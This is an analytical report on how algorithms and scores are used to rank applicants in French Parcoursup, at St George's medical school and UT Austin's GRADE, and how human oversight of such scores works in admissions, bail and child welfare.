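Tiberj argues that using raw marks treats achievement as purely individual, when it also depends on the teacher and the class. Among Bordeaux applicants with marks of 16 to 17 in philosophy, those from state schools were on average 4.3 points above their class, and those from private schools 3.7. To explain the difference, he suggests that private-school pupils may have stronger classmates, that their schools may inflate marks, and that a good pupil may gain skill and confidence from being among other good pupils.

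The formula makes the same correction whether Anna's teacher was generous or her classmates were very good, which is fair to Paul in the first case but hard on Anna in the second. In a class that averages 16, nobody can be more than 4 points above the average. Tiberj notes that pupils at one demanding, elite school would do better under the distance measure than on raw marks. The school had written to warn universities that its classes averaged 12 or 13, although its pupils averaged about 16 in the *baccalauréat*.

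He also thinks parents would find the measure harder to manipulate. A teacher who gives in to several families and raises everyone's mark leaves the distances unchanged. But a family could still move a strong pupil to a weaker class, and the pupil would gain at least as much from that move under the Bordeaux formula as under the standard tool.

### Who got through

Tiberj ran both formulas on all 4,949 applicants and compared the results at three possible cut-offs:

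| Applicants selected | Scholarship holders: standard tool | Scholarship holders: Bordeaux formula | Private-school pupils: standard tool | Private-school pupils: Bordeaux formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33 | 37 | 137 | 108 |
| 800 | 47 | 66 | 231 | 184 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 93 | 300 | 233 |

When each selected 1,000 people, the standard tool and the Bordeaux formula agreed on 87.3% of applicants. Both selected 13.9% and both turned down 73.4%. The overall figure understates the difference, because most applicants were never close to getting through, and even two unrelated rankings would agree on about 68% of them. Each formula selected about 310 people whom the other turned down. Scholarship holders made up 4.1% of those selected only by the standard tool and 13.7% of those selected only by the Bordeaux formula.

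The chance of passing the cut rose most for state-school scholarship holders, from 12.9% to 20%. It fell only for private-school pupils without a scholarship, from 17% to 13%.

This is strong evidence that the formula matters, because Tiberj compared the same people in the same year. But he built the formula at the director's request and argues for this use of algorithms, so his choice of which results to emphasize is worth checking. Of the three cutoffs, 1,000 gives the largest difference in scholarship holders, while at 500 there were only four more scholarship holders.

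Tiberj also calls the selection process socially neutral. This is roughly true for scholarship holders, who made up 9.5% of applicants and 9.3% of the 1,000 selected, but not for private-school pupils. They made up about 36% of applicants, 30% of those selected by the standard tool and 23% of those selected by the Bordeaux formula. Whether this corrects an unfair advantage or creates a disadvantage depends on why their class averages were higher, which can't be determined from the marks alone. The pupils selected by the Bordeaux formula had excellent marks, including a median of 17.1 in history and geography, but Tiberj does not report how they did after enrolling.

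The final intake is weaker evidence that the formula had an effect. Scholarship holders made up 12% of the 275 people admitted from the main list, three times their share in 2017, but the national quota alone might have produced that figure. According to Gleyo (2025), in *Quotas for scholarship recipients*, the minimum is scholarship holders' share of the applicants plus two percentage points, with a floor of 5%. For Bordeaux that comes to almost 12%. The formula could still have changed which scholarship holders got in and how many places went to private-school pupils.

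### Weighting by school without naming the school

According to Tiberj, the law forbids committees to adjust the formula for an applicant's school, so they can't add a point for a famous *lycée* or for one in a poor area. But the class average contains some of the same information. If classes average 15 at one school and 12 at another, subtracting the class average from each applicant's grade has roughly the same effect as giving everyone at the second school a three-point bonus.

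The two methods differ. The Bordeaux adjustment varies by class and by subject, so two pupils at the same school can get different corrections. It also takes no account of poverty, so a struggling school whose teachers mark generously gets no help from it.

Whether this is a workaround depends on the purpose of the ban. The formula complies if the aim is to keep a school's reputation out of the decision, but not if the aim is to make a mark of 15 out of 20 worth the same everywhere in France, which Tiberj describes as the principle behind the standard tool. Sciences Po Bordeaux also wanted a more equal intake from different areas and had long run a preparation programme with partner schools in its region. With a cut at 1,000, the new formula selected 90 pupils from that programme, compared with 68 under the standard tool.

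Still, the school's new method looks like a proper use of discretion. Parcoursup supplies the class averages, committees do not have to use the decision-aid tool, and the school's selection committees formally chose the method and set the coefficients. It would have been a workaround if a committee member had quietly raised the marks of pupils from partner schools.

The committees read the files later. Staff added a mark for the file to the formula's mark, but only for applicants who had passed the cut. With a cut at 1,000, almost 3,950 people would have been eliminated on marks alone, whatever their letters said. For them, the ministry's assurance that no application is examined entirely by machine is true only if choosing the formula counts as examining their applications.

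### A higher quota at Paris 1

Staff on the political science degree at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne instead used the quota for scholarship holders. The regional education authority proposed a minimum of 9%, and the staff set themselves a target of 33%.

Under the rule Gleyo describes, a 9% minimum implies that about 7% of applicants held scholarships. To give that group 9% of its offers, a course has to accept them at about 1.3 times the rate for everyone else. To give them 33%, it has to accept them at about 6.5 times the rate. If the committee had ranked no scholarship holders near the top, a 9% quota would put the first three in places 1, 12 and 23 of the call order, and a 33% quota would put them in places 1, 4 and 7. With 1,000 applicants, 70 of them scholarship holders, a course could maintain the 33% quota for only about 210 offers before it ran out of scholarship holders.

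Tiberj says that a course may aim above the official rate but must find its own way to get there. His article cites a March 2019 *Nouvel Obs* piece in whose headline the Paris 1 staff say they "subverted" Parcoursup to create social diversity. The word seems too strong, because they announced their target publicly and the rules allowed it. But in a year when some departments were boycotting the ranking, staff who disliked the platform may have preferred saying they had subverted it to saying they had made good use of it.

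A quota guarantees a result for the group it covers, which a formula like the one in Bordeaux can't do. The difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. Until 2024 parents had to apply for the school scholarship, so even the poorest pupils did not count towards the quota if their parents had not applied.

The size of the quota also matters. Gleyo found that the national quotas helped scholarship holders from the general track reach somewhat more prestigious courses, but the effect was weak. In a simulation of 2016 applications, the two extra percentage points nearly doubled the number of scholarship holders whose course changed because of the quota. Paris 1 added 24 points, far more than anything in the simulation, but the result suggests that staff had found one of the more powerful settings available to them.

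Other courses at the same university kept closer to the standard procedure. Université Paris 1 Panthéon Sorbonne's *Rapport public Parcoursup session 2023* (2023) covers two double degrees in law, with minimum rates of 11% and 15%. Staff on the law and art history degree complained that obvious differences in marking between schools, the problem Tiberj tried to solve with a formula, made files hard to assess. They started from weighted averages of the marks and dealt with the differences as far as they could when reading individual files.

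Two academics handled the 2,537 applications for 60 places on the law and history degree. They used the decision-aid tool to pick out applicants who averaged at least 13 out of 20 in the relevant subjects. They then read by hand several dozen files that the tool could not process, such as those from pupils at schools abroad. The same report includes the university's standard assurance that the algorithm helped the committee and did not replace it. By the academics' own description, though, they read files individually mainly where the calculation had failed.

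### Ranking by keyword at Paris 8

Staff on the sociology and anthropology degree at Université Paris 8 went further than staff at Bordeaux or Paris 1 and largely stopped ranking applicants by their marks. The university's *SYNTHESE PARCOURSUP CR* (2024) explains how they ranked 1,443 applicants. Half of each applicant's score depended on whether the motivation letter used expressions typical of the degree, which the department had listed on its website with instructions. A quarter depended on how little the letter resembled other texts, including model letters online and other applicants' letters.

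The last quarter came from a "profile" score based on the applicant's mark in French. Vocational pupils get higher marks on average, so staff compared each mark with the average for the same type of *baccalauréat*. They then raised the score for applicants with unusual histories, such as people changing course or returning to education, who tend to do badly elsewhere. These applicants had an average rank of 647, compared with 769 for pupils in their last year of school.

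The keywords were meant to identify people who really wanted this degree, whatever their school record, without rewarding those who could get help from well-informed families. They may still have rewarded such help, because staff noticed that the applicants who used them included people they had met at open days, and a visit takes time and someone to suggest it. 77% of applicants used none of the keywords, so the other two scores decided the order for most of the list.

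Some applicants near the top had apparently put the keywords into a request to ChatGPT. The document does not object to this, since these applicants must have read the department's website to do it.

Human review here meant checking the formula. Staff read files from the top and bottom of the list and others drawn at random. This does little for applicants whose files nobody read. But reading random files can reveal faults anywhere in the ranking, including parts a committee would never reach if it read only the files near the cutoff.

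Staff could not stop the national scholarship quota from changing their ranking afterwards. They pointed out that the quota pushes down applicants who have left school, even those as poor as the scholarship holders who move above them, because only school pupils can hold the scholarship that counts towards the quota.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

The French staff wanted to change the ranking they would otherwise have had, whereas Geoffrey Franglen, who worked at St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s, wanted to reproduce his colleagues' decisions. The resulting admission program is one of the earliest known to have discriminated against applicants.

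The Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body, published its inquiry on 25 February 1988. A week later, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) summarized the findings in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. Franglen had studied how the selectors graded application forms and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. He hoped to save work and make selection more consistent. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Only about a quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so for most applicants the screening mattered more than the interview.

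The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the surname and place of birth. The program then gave women and people from ethnic minorities a worse score, whatever their academic record. According to *A blot on the profession*, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who helped expose a discriminatory admissions program, describes what happened in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020). A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and had seen nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who processed applications, warned that it discriminated. His manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier, who was known for his work on discrimination, would not hear of it.

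Collier had seen a handwritten number on applicants' forms when he interviewed them, and wrote to the dean four times to ask how the school chose its students. He got one reply, which didn't answer the question. The dean also told him in the corridor that he would not understand the program.

In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open door while Evans was using the program. He asked Evans to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, and the score was 19. Then he asked Evans to change the applicant to a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the man would get an interview and the woman would not. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission.

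Collier was one of the main people in the story, and he wrote this 34 years later, recounting the conversations from memory. But the inquiry confirmed the discrimination. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records the government telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures.

His test took a few moments, but the school had used the program for four years without anyone in authority finding the problem. One reason is that they judged the program by how closely it matched the selectors. A selector who checked its decisions would mostly have agreed with them, since the program had learned the selectors' prejudices. Also, 60 applicants in 2,000 is only 3%, too few to stand out in a figure for overall agreement. Changing one detail of an application and leaving the rest alone reveals the discrimination however few people it affects.

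The interviewers could not have fixed the problem either, because they met only the applicants who had passed the screening. Evans could see what the program did but had no power to stop it. Collier had more standing but at first could not see inside the program. The Commission criticized both the staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew but did not report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program does, and that no one be solely responsible for any stage.

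*A blot on the profession* emphasizes that the program reflected existing bias rather than introducing new bias. St George's even had a better record than most London medical schools. Of its students, 12% had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The program made discrimination at St George's easier to prove because it could be run twice on the same form with only the name changed. Westminster may have been no fairer, but nobody could test its selectors that way. The program also applied the discrimination to every form, so no applicant had a chance of reaching a more open-minded selector.

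### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator) because, like St George's, it had past decisions that a system could learn from and too many forms to read. Its doctoral programme received about 650 applications in 2012, up from about 250 in 2000. Under the old procedure, every file got at least two full reviews. Waters and Miikkulainen, who built the system to reduce this load, estimated in *GRADE* (2013; journal version 2014) that the old procedure would now take about 1,400 reviews and 700 hours of professors' time.

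GRADE estimated the probability that the committee would admit an applicant. It turned each applicant's file into a list of numbers, *x*, multiplied each number by a weight learned from past decisions, *w*, and added the results to get a total, *w·x*. The estimated probability was 1/(1 + e^(−*w·x*)), so a total of 0 gave 50%, 2 gave 88%, and −2 gave 12%. The system converted the probability into a score from 0 to 5, like the ones professors gave, and listed the parts of the file that had influenced the score most.

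During training, the builders penalized the model for the total size of its weights. This pushes a weight to zero unless it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. The final model used 58 of 427 possible features, including grades, test scores, words in recommendation letters and the applicant's previous university.

The model took account of an applicant's university partly by using the committee's past admission rate for people from it. As a simplified example, suppose the model starts by assuming one admission in five applications. If the committee had rejected all ten earlier applicants from a university, the model would add those rejections to its starting assumption and count one admission in fifteen, so its estimate for that university would fall from 20% to about 7%. The next applicant from there would start at a disadvantage because the committee had rejected other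 people.

Professors used the scores to check the very weak and very strong files quickly and spend most of their time on the ones in between, much as some French committees do after sorting by marks. Waters and Miikkulainen reported that the number of full reviews per applicant fell by 71% and total reading time by at least 74%. If the old procedure would have needed 1,400 full reviews, a 71% cut leaves about 400 for some 650 applicants, so many files must have received only the quick check.

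The model had no information about publications, awards or who had written the recommendation letters. The builders also left out the applicant's statement of purpose because the text did not improve the model's predictions. They told reviewers what was missing and asked them to pay particular attention to it. That is more guidance than most staff in this field seem to get, but it could do little to help a professor who had only a minute or two to confirm that a file was weak.

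Inside Higher Ed, a news site about American colleges, reported that every application had at least one human reviewer, but some had only one. Steve Rolston, chair of physics at the University of Maryland, was not reassured, because he thought that anyone told that the algorithm had scored an applicant low would inevitably read the file differently.

The public objection to GRADE came from outside the university, after the system had been in use for seven years. Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics in California, criticized it on Twitter on 30 November 2020, the day before its builders were due to speak at Maryland. Critics pointed out that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. Manish Raghavan, who studied algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody appeared to have checked how scores differed between demographic groups.

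Miikkulainen defended the system in The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). As an experiment, the builders gave the model each applicant's gender and ethnic origin, and it assigned both zero weight. Miikkulainen concluded that reviewers had not used either in their decisions.

The experiment rules out the kind of direct penalty that Collier found at St George's. But it doesn't show that the decisions were fair, because the training method also drops a feature when others already carry the same information. If recommenders described women as caring and men as trailblazing, and the committee preferred trailblazers, the model could learn that preference from the letters without using gender as a feature. A better check would have compared the scores of men and women with similar records, then tested whether the features that separated them were related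 to research ability.

Miikkulainen also said that, as far as the builders could measure, the process "did not add biases". Even if that is right, St George's could make the same limited defence, since its program had not added any either.

While the builders were giving their talk at Maryland, their department announced on Twitter that it had stopped using GRADE, and mentioned the risk of encoding bias. The university later told The Register that the department had dropped the system early in 2020 because changes in data and software had made it hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but only the risk of bias would give the department grounds to go back over seven years of rejected applicants.

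## A field experiment on displayed scores

Steve Rolston, the Maryland physics chair who worried about GRADE, expected anyone who saw a low score to read the file differently. Lee and colleagues tested a version of that idea on 19,545 real applications during the regular admission round of 2021–22. They ran the experiment at the highly selective US university where officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each file.

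The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Raising some applicants' scores and lowering others' would have been the most direct test, but it would have meant knowingly giving officers worse information in a process that decides where people study.

### Two models that disagree

Both models used the same method and the same information from the application form, including grades, courses, essays, activities and demographic details. Neither used SAT or ACT scores or had access to recommendation letters. They differed only in their training data. Model 1 was trained on decisions from the 2020–21 season, and Model 2 on decisions from both 2019–20 and 2020–21.

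Model 1 ranked the admitted applicant higher in 86.9% of pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant from past data, and Model 2 did so in 87.8%. Their average scores were also nearly identical, at 5.48, but the two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The average gap across all applicants was about one and a half points, and the models disagreed most often in the middle of the scale.

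Two models can be equally good overall and still disagree about a particular person, much as two experienced admission officers can. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. The same applicant might have received a 5 instead of a 7 if the university had trained the model on one more year of past decisions.

### Measuring algorithmic sensitivity

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how far such arbitrary differences carry over into decisions. They call this algorithmic sensitivity and define it as

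E[Y(high) − Y(low)]

Here Y(high) is 1 if an applicant would get in when officers see the higher of the two scores, and 0 otherwise. Y(low) is defined the same way for the lower score, and E is the average over all applicants on whom the models disagree. A value of 0.10 would mean the higher score raises the chance of admission by 10 percentage points. The definition does not require anyone to know who deserved a place.

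Officers see only one score for each applicant, so nobody can observe how the same applicant would have fared with a different score. Comparing applicants who scored 8 with those who scored 6 does not isolate the score's effect, because those with an 8 usually have stronger files.

Random assignment can show how much the displayed score affects officers' decisions. Suppose Model 1 gives 1,000 applicants an 8 and Model 2 gives them all a 6. A coin toss for each applicant decides which score officers see, so about 500 files show an 8 and 500 show a 6. If officers admit 50 people from the first group and 40 from the second, the rates are 10% and 8%. The two groups should be alike in grades, essays and everything else, apart from chance differences, so the best estimate of officers' sensitivity to the displayed score is two percentage points.

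Some applicants score higher under Model 1 and others under Model 2. Lee and colleagues therefore made the comparison separately for these two groups and then averaged the results. If they had compared all applicants with a displayed Model 1 score to all those with a displayed Model 2 score, any effect would have largely cancelled out, since each model gave the higher score about half the time.

### The result

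The models disagreed on 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when shown the higher score and about 4.0% when shown the lower one. The estimated sensitivity was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.33. If the scores had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five (p = 0.21).

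Admission rates nevertheless rose steadily with the displayed score. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores were "consequential inputs" to the decisions, but it would also happen even if officers never saw the scores. The models learned to predict admission from the same grades, courses and essays that officers read. An applicant with a 9 is more likely to get in than one with a 4 because the file is more like those the university has admitted before. Only the random part of the experiment can show the effect of the score itself.

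### How much the result rules out

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out substantial sensitivity, which is fair if one point is small. But about 96% of these applicants were going to be rejected anyway, and for someone with a 4% chance of admission, an extra point raises that chance by a quarter.

In the experiment, about 7,150 applicants had the lower of their two scores displayed. An effect of one percentage point would mean that roughly 70 of them missed a place because the lower score was randomly chosen for display. The central estimate of 0.42 would mean about 30. Most officers would never notice an effect this small in their own work, but a university would have trouble explaining it to the applicants affected.

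The average may also hide differences between groups. For applicants from racial and ethnic groups that the university counts as underrepresented, the estimate was +1.6 points with a standard error of 1.2. Lee and colleagues describe the estimates for all groups as small and not statistically distinguishable from zero. But with only 1,740 applicants in this group, the data can't rule out an effect of nearly four points. This matters because Model 2 scored these applicants about half a point higher on average than Model 1.

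Lee and colleagues also checked whether the effect grew with the gap between the two scores. If officers followed the score, seeing a 9 instead of a 4 should matter more than seeing a 7 instead of a 6. The researchers report that the effects varied erratically in size and direction, and treat this as further evidence that officers were not following the score.

There is a mistake in that breakdown. Among applicants whom Model 1 scored three points higher than Model 2, officers admitted 5.3% when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. By the paper's own definition, the effect is +3.7 points, but the paper prints it as −3.7. The signs are reversed for every size of gap where Model 1 gave the higher score, although the overall result is correct. Combining both directions, the published admission rates give this picture:

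| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 |

Across gaps of two to six points, the admission rate was about 4.2% with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower one. The difference of 1.1 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.4, so chance alone would rarely produce it.

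This is a reason for caution about the null result, but it doesn't prove that officers followed the score. Grouping the data after seeing them makes it more likely that an effect will appear by chance. The effect also doesn't grow steadily, and at five points it is strongly in the opposite direction, though that figure rests on only 12 admissions. The displayed score made little difference on average, but it is much less certain than the paper suggests that it made none when the models were further apart.

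### Ignoring the score or discounting small differences

Lee and colleagues point out that two kinds of behaviour could produce their result. Officers may pay little attention to the score, or they may take it seriously but treat it as approximate. In the second case, an officer might read a file scored 7 the same way as one scored 6, but give up quickly on a file scored 1.

The difference matters a great deal if the model has a serious fault. Suppose it gives applicants from small rural schools a 3 when their files deserve an 8. Officers who ignore the score would treat these applicants as they always had, but officers who discount only small differences in score would probably put the files at the bottom of the pile.

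Few cases in the experiment could separate the two. Fewer than 700 applicants had scores five or more points apart, and very few of them got in. Researchers could create larger gaps only by knowingly showing officers wrong scores, which the experiment was designed to avoid.

Telling the two kinds of behaviour apart would therefore require observing the officers to see whether they sort their files by score, how long they spend on a file scored 2, and whether anyone mentions the score in committee. Researchers have done this kind of work in courts. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), qualitative studies consistently find that court staff have mixed opinions about risk scores, and that some use them more than others in pretrial hearings. An average over a whole office would hide that variation.

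Observation would also reveal effects that the experiment couldn't detect because it recorded only who got in. For example, a low score could have led an officer to read a file late in the evening, after forty others, without changing decisions often enough to show up in the admission results.

The experiment provides no evidence of workarounds, because officers could give the score whatever weight they liked, including none. It also doesn't show effective oversight. An officer who checks every score and corrects the bad ones would produce a sensitivity near zero, but so would one who doesn't know the score is there. Lee and colleagues make this point themselves and mention Ben Green's warning that institutions use human oversight to justify faulty systems.

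For the same reason, the result would only partly answer the SCHUFA question of whether a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score. It suggests that these officers did not, at least when the choice was between two plausible numbers. But every file carried a score, so the experiment doesn't show what officers would have decided without one.

### Dashboards of school context

In *Admitting Students in Context*, Bastedo, Bell and colleagues (2022) asked admission staff at eight selective American universities to reread applications from previous years. A random share of the files included a dashboard from the College Board, which runs the SAT. The dashboard rated the disadvantage of the applicant's school and neighbourhood from 1 to 100 and compared the applicant's SAT score with those of schoolmates.

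This number describes an applicant's circumstances rather than predicting who will get in, and officers decide how to use it. The researchers also chose applicants close to the borderline, where extra information was most likely to make a difference, and staff reread more than 18,000 files.

On average, the dashboard's disadvantage rating had no effect on officers' recommendations on real files. Officers were just as favourable to disadvantaged applicants without it. By contrast, in the earlier simulation with 311 officers, detailed school information made them 26–28% more likely to admit the low-income applicant.

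Everyone in the experiment did change their behaviour. In the original decisions, an applicant 50 points higher on the disadvantage scale had about 1.3 times the odds of admission of an otherwise similar applicant. When staff reread files without the dashboard, the figure was about 1.7. Before the rereading, the researchers had given staff a short introduction that stressed the importance of an applicant's surroundings. Staff then seem to have looked harder for clues in the essays, recommendation letters and school profiles already in the files.

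This could also happen with a displayed score. A university that introduces one usually trains its staff and explains what the number is for, and the training may change how they read every file. An experiment like the one by Lee and colleagues would not detect this, because all its officers worked in an office that had already adopted the scores.

Bastedo and colleagues did find effects in parts of the data. When officers knew little about a school, the dashboard helped applicants who had done well compared with their schoolmates. An extra 100 SAT points relative to the school raised the chance of a favourable recommendation by about two percentage points. The disadvantage rating also seemed to help applicants at the more holistic universities, but that result meets only a looser standard of statistical significance than the usual one.

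The readers knew that their recommendations would not affect anyone. They did not have to find money for financial aid or worry about whether a student would struggle. A larger study followed 43 colleges before and after they began using Landscape, a later version of the dashboard, in real decisions. Brookings' *Can better information on applicants’ backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges?* reports that the most disadvantaged applicants' chance of admission rose by five percentage points, or about a quarter, but their chance of enrolling did not change.

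Those results come from real decisions, but the colleges chose when to adopt the tool. A college that had just decided to admit more disadvantaged students might have adopted Landscape for that reason and admitted more of them even without it. The researchers were also current or former College Board employees. The College Board has since announced, in *An Update on Landscape*, that it will discontinue the tool, and mentioned changing federal and state policy on using such information.

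### Advisers at Georgia State

Unlike the admission experiments, a trial at Georgia State University produced a written record of information that staff had and the software lacked. The trial concerned advising for enrolled students, not admission. From 2016, the university randomly assigned 520 students to an intensive programme in which advisers used an early-warning system, and 517 to ordinary advising. After six years, the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher in the intensive programme.

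Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined the records of the five advisers who ran the programme. The advisers had logged 5,269 meetings using a list of 20 standard actions, such as correcting a timetable or suggesting career counselling, and added 1,888 comments. The comments often mentioned money problems, family circumstances or career plans that weren't in the university's database.

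The researchers then looked for signs that advisers used this knowledge to decide whom to help. They compared students who looked alike in the available data and found that, for five kinds of help, those who received it later had different results from those who did not. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of all the actions advisers took were plausibly based on knowledge that an algorithm would not have had.

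If students who got career counselling did better than similar students who did not, the advisers may have picked the right people, or the counselling may help everyone. The researchers prove that records of this kind cannot show by themselves which explanation is right. The warning system's old risk scores were also unavailable, so nobody could check how often advisers went against them. The trial compared two whole advising programmes, so the better graduation rate doesn't show that the advisers' judgement was responsible. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial with a significant benefit.

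Even so, researchers can use the comments to examine what an adviser added. Talkad Sukumar and colleagues found that admission reviewers often leave their reasoning out of the official record, so a university that wanted to repeat this analysis for admission would first have to get its officers to write more down.

### Child welfare and the courts

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores, even though overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. The screeners were still using the tool, because their decisions changed after the county introduced it. Using scores in general but resisting wrong ones is close to what oversight rules are meant to produce, and the admission experiment could not have detected this pattern.

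Algorithmic tools can also correct staff judgments. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children the algorithm rated low-risk. The researchers suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

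The evidence on judges is more mixed. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores for sentencing in Virginia. Judges used the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But they were more lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated as high-risk, which suggests that they considered more than the chance of another crime. The scores did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety. An earlier version of the paper adds that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

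Whether a tool gives a number or a recommendation also seems to matter. Bail judges in Kentucky already had access to a risk score when, in June 2011, a new policy began recommending that they not require money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases. The score ran from 0 to 24. According to the Minneapolis Fed, scores up to 13 counted as low or moderate risk, so the recommendation applied to a defendant with 13 points but not to one with 14.

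Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this cut-off and the date of the change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright attributes the increase to judges' fear of blame. If someone they release then commits a crime, they can say that the official recommendation was to release.

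Judges still often overruled the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67% after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. The rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the early gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. The judges' overrides also increased racial inequality, whereas the Allegheny screeners' discretion had reduced it.

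The university that Lee and colleagues studied showed its officers a score without a recommendation. Software at another university might display "recommend reject" instead of a 2. An officer who admitted the applicant anyway would then have to defend that decision if the student later failed, while one who followed the recommendation would have some protection from blame. The small effect of the score at one university is therefore weak evidence about tools that recommend decisions.

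In bail decisions, researchers can also estimate whether overrides improve on the algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The study could measure this by whether released defendants committed offences or missed court, the main outcomes bail is supposed to prevent. Colleges have no comparable measure of whether an officer was right to admit an oboist with a low score.

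## What French audits and inquiries found

Fieldwork on French selection committees covers a few courses at a time, but *Un premier bilan de l'accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2020), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, covers nearly all of them. The auditors obtained the full data for the 2018 and 2019 seasons of Parcoursup and for the last year of its predecessor, APB. No other outside body had all of this data. They could see the coefficients that committees had entered in the decision-aid tool and the resulting rankings, and they studied about 15,000 local ranking procedures. They also visited nine universities and 17 secondary schools.

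Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee has reported to parliament about once a year since January 2019, relying mostly on hearings and ministry figures. Courbon and Gumbs, who ran the National Assembly's rapid inquiry of February 2026, looked at the platform mainly from the applicants' side.

### How far committees automated the ranking

The ministry's tool already existed under APB, when only selective courses ranked applicants. Its use grew quickly once ordinary university degrees had to rank them too:

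| | 2017 (APB) | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses using the tool | 22% | 36% | 33% |
| Applications processed with the tool | 24% | 64% | 66% |
| Candidates with at least one application sorted by the tool | 58% | 89% | 92% |
| Candidates given a bonus by hand | 50,070 | 15,241 | 13,255 |
| Candidates given an automatic bonus | 148,477 | 347,146 | 462,015 |

In 2019 a third of courses used the tool, and these courses received two thirds of all applications. They averaged about 930 applications each, compared with about 240 for the other courses. Committees seem to have used the tool mostly when they had too many applications to read.

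These figures understate automation, because a committee that avoids the ministry's tool may use its own formula. Sports science admission committees, for example, shared a spreadsheet that the field's national association of deans and directors had designed. Courbon and Gumbs wrote in 2026 that committees "most often" use automated tools, but gave no count.

Even the number of courses that used the tool in 2018 is uncertain. In the ethics committee's first report, *Rapport au parlement du Comité Ethique et Scientifique de Parcoursup*, Lenoir, Berry and colleagues put the share at 23.4%, compared with the auditors' 36%. Among ordinary university degrees, they put it at 56.5%. The auditors counted every course with a calculated average in the tool's database, which might include courses that tried the tool and then ranked their candidates another way.

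Of the figures in the records, the two rows on bonuses come closest to measuring individual attention. Staff give a bonus by hand when they decide that a particular candidate deserves extra points, while an automatic bonus goes to a whole group. The number of bonuses given by hand fell by more than two thirds between 2017 and 2018, although many more courses were ranking candidates. By 2019, automatic bonuses reached 35 times as many people.

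The fall in manual bonuses could partly reflect staff moving their corrections to spreadsheets. According to Lenoir and colleagues, when someone changes a mark in the tool, it stores the change, the person's name and the reason, so an auditor can find the correction years later. If the same person exports the list to a spreadsheet, moves a candidate up 40 places and loads it back, the auditor sees only the new order.

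### Working out what counted

A committee's coefficients do not fully explain its ranking. If a law degree gives economics a high coefficient, but few applicants studied it or nearly all of them got similar marks in it, the coefficient will hardly affect the order. In 2018 the marks of the middle half of candidates spanned 4.6 points in mathematics but only 3.3 in history and geography. A committee that gives the two subjects equal coefficients will therefore usually let mathematics count for more, perhaps without intending to.

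The auditors therefore worked backwards from the results. They trained a statistical model to predict each candidate's rank from 56 characteristics, including marks, type of *baccalauréat*, school, sex and three variables about the motivation letter. They then estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. They published the results for two law degrees in Paris and two scientific preparatory classes in the Paris region, all with far more applicants than places:

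| Estimated weight in the committee's ranking | Law 1 | Law 2 | Preparatory class 1 | Preparatory class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and school report | 90% | 80% | 76% | 60% |
| Motivation letter | 0% | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| School, sex, nationality and first name | 2% | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| All criteria that are easy to automate | 97% | 88% | 81% | 60% |

The auditors concluded that the first law degree had almost certainly ranked its candidates entirely by machine. They had weaker evidence for the preparatory classes, where they rated the model's precision at only 45 and 51, compared with 82 and 90 for the two law degrees. Factors outside the model therefore decided much of the preparatory classes' rankings, and these may have included teachers' judgement of individual files.

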